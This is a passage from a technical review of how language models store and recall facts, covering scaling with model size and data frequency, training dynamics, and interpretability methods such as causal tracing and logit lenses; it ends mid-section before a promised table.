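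Smith and colleagues fitted the equation to 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. All 16 are dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. The fit gave $\alpha = 1.48$, $\beta = 0.46$ and $\gamma = -5.19$. With these values, the equation predicts the following quality scores:

| Model size | Climate change | School dropout prevention in rural areas |
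|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70B | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405B | 0.81 | 0.35 |

By this estimate, a 405B model does slightly better on the obscure topic than an 8B model does on climate change. Doubling a model's size has about the same effect as having nine times as many works on the topic. Each fact would appear less than nine times as often, though, because new papers mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones.

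The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout. The rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, but both figures are far outside the range of the data.

The equation explains 60% of the variation in quality ($R^2 = 0.60$). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18%. Differences in training probably explain much of the rest, since models with equal parameter counts differed by up to 0.23 in quality. The equation fits better within a single model family, with $R^2$ between 0.74 and 0.94, but each of those fits uses only three to six models.

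The coefficients describe scholarly references and may not apply to facts such as capitals or birthplaces. The prompt didn't specify which papers to name, so the score reflects the ones each model was most confident about. The proxy $S$ is ambiguous because a topic with more publications has both more facts to learn and more mentions of each fact. Nobody outside the companies can check how closely $S$ tracks frequency in the training data.

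Smith also has a conflict of interest, having co-founded SourceVerify. The other four researchers ran the comparison with human raters, who agreed with the service 94.4% of the time. In every disagreement, SourceVerify had failed to confirm a real paper, so it doesn't seem to have inflated the scores.

The median reference that Llama 3.1 8B got right had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. Across ten models from four families, larger models correctly named less-cited papers, as one would expect if a paper's citations roughly track how often training texts mention it.

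Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, avoided the proxy by testing 24 models whose training text they could search. The models had between 14 million and 176 billion parameters. For 12,671 facts in 15 relations, the researchers counted the documents that mention the subject, the object, or both. If $P(s)$, $P(o)$ and $P(s,o)$ are the corresponding shares of all documents, their measure starts from

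$$I(s,o) = P(s,o) \log_2 \frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}$$

This measure is higher for pairs that appear together often, and more often than chance would produce. Suppose that, in a million documents, "Uganda" appears in 1,000, "Kampala" in 300, and both in 200. Chance would put them together in 0.3 documents, so the logarithm is about 9.4. Suppose "Apple" and "Cupertino", the city of its headquarters, also share 200 documents, but "Apple" appears in 50,000 and "Cupertino" in 1,000. Chance would now produce 50 shared documents, so the logarithm is only 2. The Ugandan pair scores nearly five times as high for the same number of shared documents, because "Apple" appears in many other contexts.

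Jiang and colleagues take the logarithm of $I$ and rescale it to between 0 and 1, which gives a value they call MI, for mutual information. They then add the number of parameters $\Phi$ to get Size-dependent Mutual Information (SMI):

$$\text{SMI} = \text{MI}^{\,1 + 1/\log_2 \Phi}$$

The exponent moves closer to 1 as a model grows, which raises SMI slightly. The table shows how well three measures predicted each model's accuracy in answering without documents:

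| Model | $R^2$, shared documents only | $R^2$, MI | $R^2$, SMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 0.240 | 0.375 | 0.378 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.454 | 0.522 | 0.526 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.574 | 0.799 | 0.803 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.602 | 0.853 | 0.856 |
| BLOOM 176B | 0.644 | 0.764 | 0.766 |

Accounting for how often the subject and object appear separately improves the prediction a lot, while the size term adds almost nothing. Size can still matter, because each $R^2$ comes from a single model. Within one model the exponent is the same for every fact, so it can't explain why the model knows some facts and not others. The exponent also barely changes with size. An MI of 0.5 becomes an SMI of 0.486 for the 14M model and 0.490 for the 12B one, although their accuracies differ far more. SMI is therefore good evidence about the training text, but Smith and colleagues' equation is more informative about how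 text and size combine.

These $R^2$ values also describe groups of facts, because Jiang and colleagues grouped facts with similar scores and predicted each group's average accuracy. For single facts, predictions for Pythia 12B had a mean squared error of 0.075, or a typical error of about 27 percentage points. Document counts can predict what share of moderately common facts a model will know, but they can't reliably predict whether it knows a particular one.

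Even for the facts with the highest SMI, four of the larger models reached only 53% to 63% accuracy. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can retain only a limited amount of knowledge from pretraining alone. But the questions were open-ended and asked in 20 wordings, and the answers were generated with some randomness, so in many of these misses the model could have stored the fact but failed to recall it.

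### Why small models lose rare facts

Smith and colleagues chose their equation to reflect interference between stored items. In their account, more parameters reduce this interference, as in an associative memory, and more mentions strengthen an item's signal, so a small model loses the rarest items first. They acknowledge that their data fit this account but don't rule out others.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied how such competition plays out during training. They started with a simple network that learns several tasks at once but has room for only $N$ features, where $N$ is its width. A feature here is a direction in the network's internal state that carries information useful for a task. Task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the training data, and the importance $\lambda_{k,j}$ of its $j$-th feature is how much the error on that task falls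 when the network has the feature. Huang and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest average error keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility:

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

In one example, a common task makes up 92% of the data and has three features, with importance 1, 1/4 and 1/9. A rare task makes up the other 8% and has one feature, with importance 1.

| Feature | Frequency × importance | Utility |
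|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.92 × 1 | 0.920 |
| Common task, second | 0.92 × 1/4 | 0.230 |
| Common task, third | 0.92 × 1/9 | 0.102 |
| Rare task | 0.08 × 1 | 0.080 |

A network of width three learns only the common task's features, while one of width four also learns the rare task's feature. The narrower network could represent the rare feature and would learn it if trained on the rare task alone. On the mixed data, however, learning it would mean dropping the third common feature, which would raise the average error by 0.022. More training on the same mixture doesn't change this, but the network does learn the rare feature if the rare task's share rises above 10%, because that feature then has a higher utility than the third common one.

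Training a narrow network on rare examples pushes it towards the rare feature, but this increases its error on the common task, and the many common examples that follow reverse the change. A wide network has already learned nearly everything the common task requires, so common examples barely change its weights, and the rare feature remains until the next rare example strengthens it.

Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for a stretch of training, such as 1,280 steps, and then supplying all the missing examples in one batch, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks forgot almost all they learned from each of these batches before the next one, while wide networks remembered enough to improve from one to the next.

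They also argue from published scaling laws that more data can't fully replace size. In these laws, a language model's loss depends on its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L_0$, $A$, $B$ and the two exponents are constants, unrelated to those in Smith and colleagues' equation. Unlimited data would remove the last term but leave the middle one. Huang and colleagues use $\alpha \approx 0.46$, which makes the middle term about 2.9 times as large for a model one-tenth the size, however long it trains. The original 2022 estimate for this formula was about 0.34, which makes it 2.2 times as large. Huang and colleagues note that the law may not hold in the limit of unlimited data.

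To see whether real language models behave like the simple network, researchers trained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. Into this text they injected short sequences from two artificial tasks. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The frequency of the injected examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

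The larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies. They predicted the training examples better and did better on examples they hadn't seen, though for modular addition this required both a larger model and a fairly high frequency. When the comparison examples came in bursts, long gaps between them made learning worse, even though the total number of examples was unchanged.

Huang and colleagues also compared gradients, the weight changes computed from a batch of text. In the 20M model, gradients from ordinary text often lined up with the direction that mattered for the comparison task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.10. In the 1B model, the average was almost exactly zero. The measurement covered only the neurons most important to the task, but it fits the idea that ordinary text disturbs rare material less in a larger model.

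The injected tasks follow rules, so applying these results to facts is an inference. A model that has learned the hidden order can compare two tokens it has never seen together, but it can't work out Uganda's capital from the capitals of other countries. The simple network also uses separate features for different tasks, while facts about African capitals presumably share some. Still, overwriting doesn't seem to require a rule, and the larger models also did better on the examples they had trained on, which is closer to learning facts.

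Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, injected text that was much more like facts. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them as they resumed training partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased. At every step, the researchers measured the log-probability the models assigned to key phrases from the passages.

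Each time a fact appeared, its log-probability rose within a few dozen steps, then fell as the model trained on other text. Repeating identical wording produced larger gains than paraphrasing, but those gains also faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the log-probabilities were similar in both conditions.

A single appearance of a fact in the training data raised its log-probability more in the 7B model than in the 1B model. But a 7B model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per appearance than one trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer training helps mainly because it exposes the model to more facts, and to each fact more often.

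A simple calculation shows how the gain from each appearance and the amount forgotten combine. Suppose every mention of a fact adds $g$ to its log-probability, and a share $r$ of the accumulated gain survives until the next mention. After many mentions, the total gain just after a mention approaches

$$\frac{g}{1 - r}$$

If each mention of a fact adds a gain $g$ of 1, and the share $r$ that survives until the next mention is 50%, the total levels off at 2. Doubling $g$ would bring the total to 4, while raising $r$ to 90% instead would bring it to 10. Rare facts have a low $r$ because so much other text comes between mentions. Chang and colleagues' result suggests larger models have a higher $g$, and Huang and colleagues' result suggests they also have a higher $r$. Real forgetting roughly follows a power law instead of removing a fixed share, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they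 show why a modest advantage in retention could determine whether a model ever learns a rare fact.

### The order in which facts arrive

Facts that appear often don't only compete with rare ones. They can also help a model develop the machinery it needs to learn facts at all. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found this by training small transformers, mostly with 44 million parameters, on invented biographies much like Allen-Zhu and Li's. Training went through three phases:

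1. The model quickly learned general statistics, such as which cities are common birthplaces.
2. Its performance stopped improving at the level of an ideal model that knows these statistics but nothing about any individual.
3. It began to connect people with their own attributes, and its accuracy rose steadily.

The length of the plateau in the second phase was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. During the plateau, the attention layers increasingly drew on the person's name when the model predicted an attribute, even though the model seemed to be learning nothing. Until they did, training couldn't efficiently use errors in predicting a birthplace to correct what the model stored about the name.

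To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained a fresh model but replaced its attention weights with those of a model that had already passed the plateau. The fresh model had no plateau. Attention weights from very early in training made learning slower than those of an untrained model, apparently because they focused on the kind of attribute rather than the name.

The plateau also became shorter when some people appeared more often than others, but the same imbalance slowed the learning of the less frequent people in the third phase. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally gave better results. Well-known facts in ordinary text may similarly teach a model how to look up facts about a subject before it has learned much about obscure subjects.

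The three phases appeared in models with 44 million to 400 million parameters, and the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size. Zucchet and colleagues therefore point out that some abilities that seem to emerge with size may come from the longer training that larger models usually get. However, OLMo 1B learned the injected passages much less steadily early in training than it did later or than the 7B model did, so Chang and colleagues suggest that smaller models may need more training before they can acquire facts reliably.

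Learning new facts can damage old ones after the plateau too. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training on a new group of people, the model lost much of its stored information about the original group within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new one. Its attention weights remained stable, so the damage was probably in the MLP layers. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the forgetting but didn't prevent it.

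Models also learn some kinds of relation before others. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo 7B on 160 well-known facts at 40 points during training and again at the end. The model first reached 80% accuracy on "location-based" relations, such as capitals and company headquarters, after about 104 billion tokens, and on relations whose answer is a person, such as the director of a film, after about 293 billion. Slightly before that second point, the right person was usually already among the model's ten most probable answers, so it mostly still had to learn to rank that person first.

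Hakimi and colleagues suggest that people are harder because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places. The number of plausible answers probably matters too. The study's location group includes official languages and athletes' sports, which have few common answers, and the test didn't correct for guessing. The study covered only ten relations and one model, so it can't separate these explanations or show whether a smaller model learns the relations in the same order.

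### Sudden or gradual

Average factual accuracy rises gradually with model size. Jiang and colleagues found that it increased roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and BEAR scores also rise without sudden jumps. But a smooth average could hide sudden changes in individual facts if each fact appears at a different size.

The top answer can also change suddenly as models get larger, even when the probabilities behind it change gradually. Suppose three models of increasing size give the right answer, "Kampala", a probability of 10%, 20% and 30%, while "Nairobi" stays at 25%. Only the third model's top answer is correct, although the probability of "Kampala" rose by the same amount each time and the smallest model had already partly learned the fact.

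For scholarly references, the measured effect of model size depends on the scoring. When Smith and colleagues used a stricter score that counted only whether a title matched a real paper, $\alpha$ rose from 1.48 to 2.08, meaning that quality depended more steeply on size. Going from a quality of 0.1 to 0.9 on one topic takes about a 900-fold increase in parameters with the first value and about a 130-fold increase with the second. The change is gradual under both scores.

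Partly correct references also appeared at every size. SourceVerify fully confirmed 30% of the references from Llama 8B, 63% from Llama 70B and 72% from Llama 405B. It couldn't confirm 42%, 18% and 13%, respectively. The rest included many real papers with a wrong year, author or journal. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were Robert Dahl's famous book *Polyarchy* with different publication years.

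Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report a much more sudden change. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal states into features, on Pythia 12B as it processed exam questions. They labelled the features with concepts such as "Newton's Laws Applications" and looked for the same features in nine smaller Pythia models. Fewer than 5% of the concepts were active in models of up to 160 million parameters, but about 95% were active at 410 million.

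This jump is weak evidence that facts appear suddenly. The concepts are broad topics, not facts about particular subjects, and the features came from the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. Sawmya and colleagues looked for them in each smaller model by rotating its internal states to match those of the largest. One measure of how well the states matched was only 0.34 for the smallest model and rose sharply from 410 million parameters, the same size at which the concepts appeared. The smaller models may therefore have represented some of the concepts in ways that the rotation couldn't align.

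The method also allowed only one feature to be active for each text, so a small shift in the internal state could switch one concept off and another on. In the 12B model, the share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between training steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000. The model is unlikely to have lost and relearned a large part of its knowledge so quickly. More plausibly, its internal states were changing in ways that the features, which came from the end of training, couldn't track.

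Huang and colleagues' simple network gives a better theoretical reason to expect size thresholds for single facts. Its best solution omits the rare feature at width three and fully represents it at width four. If a language model stored each fact as one such feature, facts would appear one by one as models grew. But in practice, a fact probably depends on many features that it shares with other facts, and a model can learn some of these features before the rest.

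Measurements during training suggest that models learn single facts gradually. Chang and colleagues saw the log-probability of a phrase rise a little each time the phrase appeared, then partly fall back. Zucchet and colleagues found a more abrupt change after a plateau, when the model becomes able to learn about individuals in general, but it then learns about them progressively. None of these studies followed the probabilities of the same individual facts across many model sizes. The Pythia models would suit such a test because they come in ten sizes and were trained on the same data.

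## The path of a fact through the layers

To complete "The capital of Uganda is", a model that has learned the capital still has to get "Kampala" into its internal state at "is". Researchers have traced this process by damaging, restoring or blocking parts of a network while it processes a prompt, and by decoding its intermediate states. Their results agree on a rough outline but differ between model families, and it is hard to tell what role size plays.

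### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced facts by comparing three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of the subject, so the model can no longer tell that the prompt is about Uganda.
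3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one saved state $h_i^l$, at position $i$ and layer $l$.

If $P_*(o)$ is the probability of the correct object in the corrupted run, the indirect effect of the restored state is

$$\text{IE}(h_i^l) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^l}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Suppose "Kampala" has a probability of 30% in the clean run and 5% in the corrupted one. If restoring the state at "Uganda" in layer 15 raises the probability to 17%, that state has an indirect effect of 12 percentage points.

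Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) predicts correctly. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring states at the last position of the prompt had large effects in the final layers, as expected, since the answer has to be there by then. The effects also peaked in much earlier layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

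To compare MLP and attention layers, the researchers restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time, because restoring a single output had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring attention outputs had the larger effect at the last position of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues also restored a state at the subject while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values, which is called severing the MLPs. Restoring states from the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states from higher layers kept most of its effect. Severing attention did not produce this pattern. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the last position. They tested this further by editing the weights of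 one MLP layer.

The traces looked similar in other GPT-style models with 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although the effects peaked in different layers. Attention at the subject was more prominent in the two largest models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. These models also have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL and a slightly different design, so size may not be the cause.

The averages also hide exceptions. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive state was at "Windows", not at the last word of the name. A large indirect effect shows that a state carries useful information, but not which weights put it there.

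### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the information moves. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, again only ones that the model completed correctly. Applied to Uganda, their account has three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add many facts about Uganda to the state at "Uganda", such as its capital, currency and neighbours.
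2. Attention carries information about the relation from "capital of" to the state at "is".
3. In later layers, attention from "is" back to "Uganda" extracts the capital and adds it to the state at "is".

To test the first step, they applied the unembedding matrix to the state at the last subject token and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling early MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. The measure is loose, since a word can appear in a passage without describing the subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

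To find out when information reaches the last position, the researchers stopped that position from attending to chosen words in a range of layers. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, even when the prompt named the subject first.

For the third step, they looked at what each attention layer added to the last position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the top token in at least one of these additions was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP additions. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so attention wasn't simply copying the most prominent token from it.

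Some facts may also be stored in attention weights. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. Among the cases where attention extracted the answer, a head's weights alone linked a token of the subject to the answer in 30.2% for GPT-2 XL and 39.3% for GPT-J. The test is approximate because it uses the original token vectors instead of the enriched states that the heads receive.

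The account leaves out nearly a third of the GPT-2 XL prompts, in which no attention layer had the answer as its top token. It also describes only successful recall, though it suggests where recall might fail. Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on one fixed biography per person seem to fail at the first step, because a probe could rarely find the employer in the state at the person's name. That would leave later attention with nothing to extract. A model might also enrich the subject correctly but fail to extract the answer, and so encode a fact it can't recall.

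### Adding up partial answers

In the three-step account, the relation selects which fact to extract. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of the extraction doesn't depend on the relation at all. They measured how much each part of the network contributes to the score of each possible answer. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum of everything the layers have added to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the logit of token $w$ is

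$$z_w = \sum_c u_w \cdot x_c$$

where $x_c$ is what component $c$ added to the state at the last position and $u_w$ is the unembedding vector for $w$. The contribution of an attention head can be split further according to the words it draws on.

In Pythia 2.8B, they found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads draw on the subject and add to the scores of things connected with it.
- Relation heads draw on the relation and add to the scores of many objects that fit it.
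- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers also add to the scores of many objects that fit the relation.

The researchers classified a head as a subject or relation head if one source contributed more than ten times as much as the other to the correct answer's score. With invented numbers, the contributions for Uganda might look like this:

| Source of the contribution | Kampala | Nairobi | shilling |
|---|---|---|---|
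| "Uganda" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "capital of" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The sum of the two sources is enough to pick out Kampala, though neither is enough alone. Nichani and colleagues used the same kind of sum to prove that attention layers can store facts.

Subject heads add information about the subject even when it is irrelevant. When the prompt was about Michael Jordan's country, one subject head still raised the score of "basketball". Relation heads raised the scores of mostly the same cities whichever country was in the prompt.

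This account and that of Geva and colleagues can both be partly right, though they may seem to contradict each other. An attention layer adds the sum of its heads' outputs, so the correct answer could score highest in that sum even if no single head selected it. Mixed heads also use both sources.

If answers add up in this way, restricting the answer set removes part of the task. On a list of only capitals, every candidate gets the 2 points from "capital of", so those points don't affect the ranking. In practice, relation heads favour some cities over others, which may be one source of the answer priors that Ploner and colleagues measured.

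Chughtai and colleagues used a small hand-written set of prompts and counted a prompt as successful if the right answer was among the top ten tokens. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the two sources may be less separate there.

### Neurons that respond to a relation

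In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for single neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. They tested 12 relations, such as a company's CEO or a landmark's country, in the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. They measured how well each MLP neuron's output distinguished prompts about one relation from prompts about the others, and kept the 3,000 best neurons for each relation. Most of these neurons were in the middle layers.

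Setting these neurons' outputs to zero lowered accuracy for most relations on 50 new prompts about different subjects, while switching off 3,000 random neurons hardly changed it. The models still recalled some facts in every case but one (landmarks' countries in the 13B model), and switching off more neurons made them fail on more facts. So a relation seems to depend on many neurons, with different facts relying on different ones.

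Different relations can share neurons. The 3,000 neurons for a person's father and the 3,000 for a person's mother had 2,053 in common, though the two sets of prompts also shared many subjects. Prompts with different subjects can still have the same objects. There are so few continents, for example, that the same ones must be answers to both the original and the new prompts, so some of the neurons may favour common answers instead of responding to the relation.

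Switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved accuracy on another. This happened more often in the 7B model, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has less capacity to keep relations separate. But they switched off 3,000 neurons in each model, which is 0.36% of the MLP neurons in the 7B model and 0.23% in the 13B model. This difference could partly explain the milder side effects in the 13B model. They found no other consistent differences between the two sizes.

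### Differences between model families

Most of the early evidence came from GPT-style models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiments on 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. These included GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, as well as DeepSeek models that started from Llama or Qwen and received further training. For each model, they used 100 facts that it predicted correctly, and they intervened at the last subject token in three ways:

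- **Restoring** puts a module's clean output into a run with a noisy subject. This tests whether the output is enough to bring back some of the answer.
- **Severing** starts from a restored state and holds a module to its noisy output. This tests whether the recovery depends on what the module does next.
- **Blocking** sets a module's output to zero in a run without noise. This tests whether the model needs the module.

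The table shows results for the four models the researchers examined most closely. The severing columns give the percentage of the indirect effect that disappeared when the researchers severed the layer where the effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Restoring points to | Severing attention | Severing MLP | Blocking points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Early MLP | 31.3% | 69.5% | Early MLP |
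| Llama 3.2 1B | Early MLP | 10.8% | 89.4% | Early MLP |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Early attention | 8.3% | 83.6% | Early attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Early attention | −0.1% | 83.6% | Early attention |

In the GPT and Llama models, all three methods point to the MLP layers. In the Qwen models, restoring and blocking point to attention, while severing points to the MLP layers. According to Choe and colleagues, the methods disagree because information can reach a position by other routes when one attention layer is severed, but it can't bypass an MLP layer in the same way, since an MLP layer processes each position alone. They therefore consider blocking the more reliable test of attention.

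The three results could also all be correct. In "Burkina Faso", for example, the last token carries little information by itself. Suppose early attention brings "Burkina" to the state at "Faso", and MLP layers then supply the capital, Ouagadougou. Restoring the attention output would help because it puts "Burkina" back, and blocking it would hurt because the MLP layers would receive only "Faso". But once a restored state already contains "Burkina", severing attention would do little damage, while severing the MLP layers would stop them from supplying the capital.

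Combining the tokens of a name can't be the whole explanation, because restoration gave the same pattern for Qwen 2.5 1.5B with one-token subjects. Still, the example shows why a model can depend on early attention without storing its facts there. Choe and colleagues interpret their results as showing where facts are stored, but the interventions don't establish that.

The blocking experiments also measured success differently. They counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, while the restoring and severing experiments measured the probability of the correct object. A module could matter more for general associations with Uganda than for its capital, or the other way round.

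The results don't form a clear trend with size. In the blocking test, Llama 3.1 8B depended on early MLP layers and Llama 3.2 3B on early attention, but the smaller Llama 3.2 1B depended on MLP layers again. Restoring, however, pointed to the MLP layers for the 3B model. In GPT-2 Large, restoring also showed a large role for early attention, unlike in the smaller and larger GPT-2 models. Most of the Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, depended on early attention in the blocking test.

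DeepSeek's further training seems to have changed little, because its models mostly resembled the Llama or Qwen models they started from. The exception was the 7B version based on Qwen, which gave inconsistent results. The differences therefore probably come from the original models, but Llama and Qwen differ in architecture, vocabulary and training data. The researchers compared the size of the MLP layers, the number and type of attention heads, and the vocabulary, and none of these explained the differences by itself. Isolating the effect of size would require a family of models with the same design and training data, such as Pythia, which the researchers didn't test.

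### Reading a middle layer as words

Interventions show which states matter, but not what those states contain. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, decodes a state $h_l$ from layer $l$ as if it were the last:

$$P_l(w) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(h_l)\big)_w$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $N$ is the rescaling that the model applies before it. At "is" in the Uganda prompt, a middle layer might rank "not", "a" and "the" highest, with "Kampala" in 400th place and "Nairobi" in 900th. Read over the whole vocabulary, this layer seems to contain nothing about capitals. With a restricted answer set $A$, the reading becomes

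$$\hat{o}_l = \arg\max_{a \in A}\; u_a \cdot N(h_l)$$

where $u_a$ is the unembedding vector for the first token of answer $a$. If $A$ is a list of capitals, Kampala now comes first. The rest of the vocabulary has no influence, because the difference between two log-probabilities is the same as the difference between the two logits.

A restricted reading always ranks some candidate first, however, even in a layer that has no information about Uganda. One check is to repeat the reading with other countries. If Kampala also ranks first for Kenya and Peru, the layer favours Kampala regardless of the subject. Reading only the first token also can't distinguish San José, San Salvador and San Marino if all three begin with the token "San".

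Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, found another way to remove the common words, which is to subtract the states of two similar prompts before decoding:

$$\Delta z = W_U\,(h_{\text{capital}} - h_{\text{currency}})$$

The model was Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, and the prompts were "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". At "Japan", the ordinary logit lens gave "is" as the top token for both, because "is" is the likely next word. In late layers, the difference between the two states gave tokens such as "capitals" and "city" on the capital side, and "denomination" and "devalue" on the currency side. So the state at "Japan" already contained the relation, even though the top token didn't show it.

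One word later, at "is", the capital side gave "Tokyo", "London", "Paris" and "Beijing", and the currency side gave "yen", "dollar" and "yuan". The foreign capitals are consistent with relation heads that raise the scores of capitals in general. Subtraction removes much of what the two prompts share, including information about Japan, so the other cities stand out.

Tuomi selected the published examples from several hundred readings, and many other contrasts gave no legible words. The words also vary between networks. For a given contrast, five networks that differed only in their random starting weights shared 8% of their top ten tokens on average, although all five represented the distinction. A missing word therefore doesn't show that a state lacks the corresponding information.

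### The Jacobian lens and longer answers

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same way as the last one. This works fairly well near the output but often fails in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, first translates the state into the terms of the final layer. It does this with a matrix that records how a small change in the state at position $t$ affects the final states at that position and later ones, averaged over many prompts:

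$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right] \qquad\qquad P_l^J(w) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(J_l h_l)\big)_w$$

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_l$ leaves the state unchanged. The Jacobian lens can pick up words the model may use later, as well as the next word, because its average includes later positions.

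Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) showed in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that $J_l$ would be the best possible linear translation if the states followed a normal distribution. Real states don't follow one, and the layers in between aren't linear, and both cause errors in the translation. In Qwen3 8B, these errors were largest in the early layers, which are furthest from the output, so the Jacobian lens is unreliable where the early MLP layers start to enrich the subject. The average also weights all pairs of positions equally, although a small share of them carry most of the influence. Using only the top 10% to 20% of positions made the lens better at finding the right words.

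Neither lens can directly show an answer that takes several tokens. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model presumably has to identify the object as a black hole to answer "event horizon". In layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token could equally be the start of "black coffee".

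Concept Lens takes high-ranking tokens as possible first words and has the model complete them into phrases. The model then reads each phrase in a fixed text to produce a vector, which is compared with the state being decoded. In tests on 2,400 prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the correct phrase was among the top ten entries in at least one of the layers examined for 36.6% of the prompts with the Jacobian lens, and for 54.5% with a related lens. An earlier method that relies on a predefined list of phrases reached 21.7%.

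Most misses happened because the correct phrase never became a candidate. When the researchers added it, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. A restricted answer set also supplies the candidates, so it could make long names much easier to read from a middle layer. But the criterion was generous, because the phrase only had to reach the top ten in one of several layers. Testing whether a state contains (Uganda, capital, Kampala) would require comparing Kampala with other capitals, and these scores don't measure how well the method would do that.

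### When the prompt contradicts the stored answer

A prompt can also contain an answer that conflicts with the stored one. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, put a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" before a question about Poland's capital. They paired each of 248 countries with every wrong capital, which gave 62,992 prompts. Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters produced either the true capital or the one in the prompt at least 80% of the time. They produced the stored answer more often when the country or the false capital was common in training text, and the results suggested that larger models also did so more often.

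In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment with 31 Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral models of up to 32 billion parameters, and added five relations. The table shows how often the models gave the stored answer on average, and how this correlated with model size. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a larger model always gave the stored answer more often than a smaller one.

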